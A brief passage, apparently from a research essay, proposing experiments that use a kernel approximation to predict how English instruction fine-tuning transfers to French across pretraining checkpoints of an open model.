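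Researchers could already run the first of these tests on the kernel approximation. They could measure the overlap between English and French requests at several checkpoints of an open model's pretraining, use each measurement to predict how far English fine-tuning will carry over to French, and then fine-tune each checkpoint. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the approximation describes instruction fine-tuning and not only fine-tuning on film reviews. The measurements would also show when the overlap appeared. Researchers could then look for its cause in the pretraining text, for example by repeating the pretraining without translated documents.
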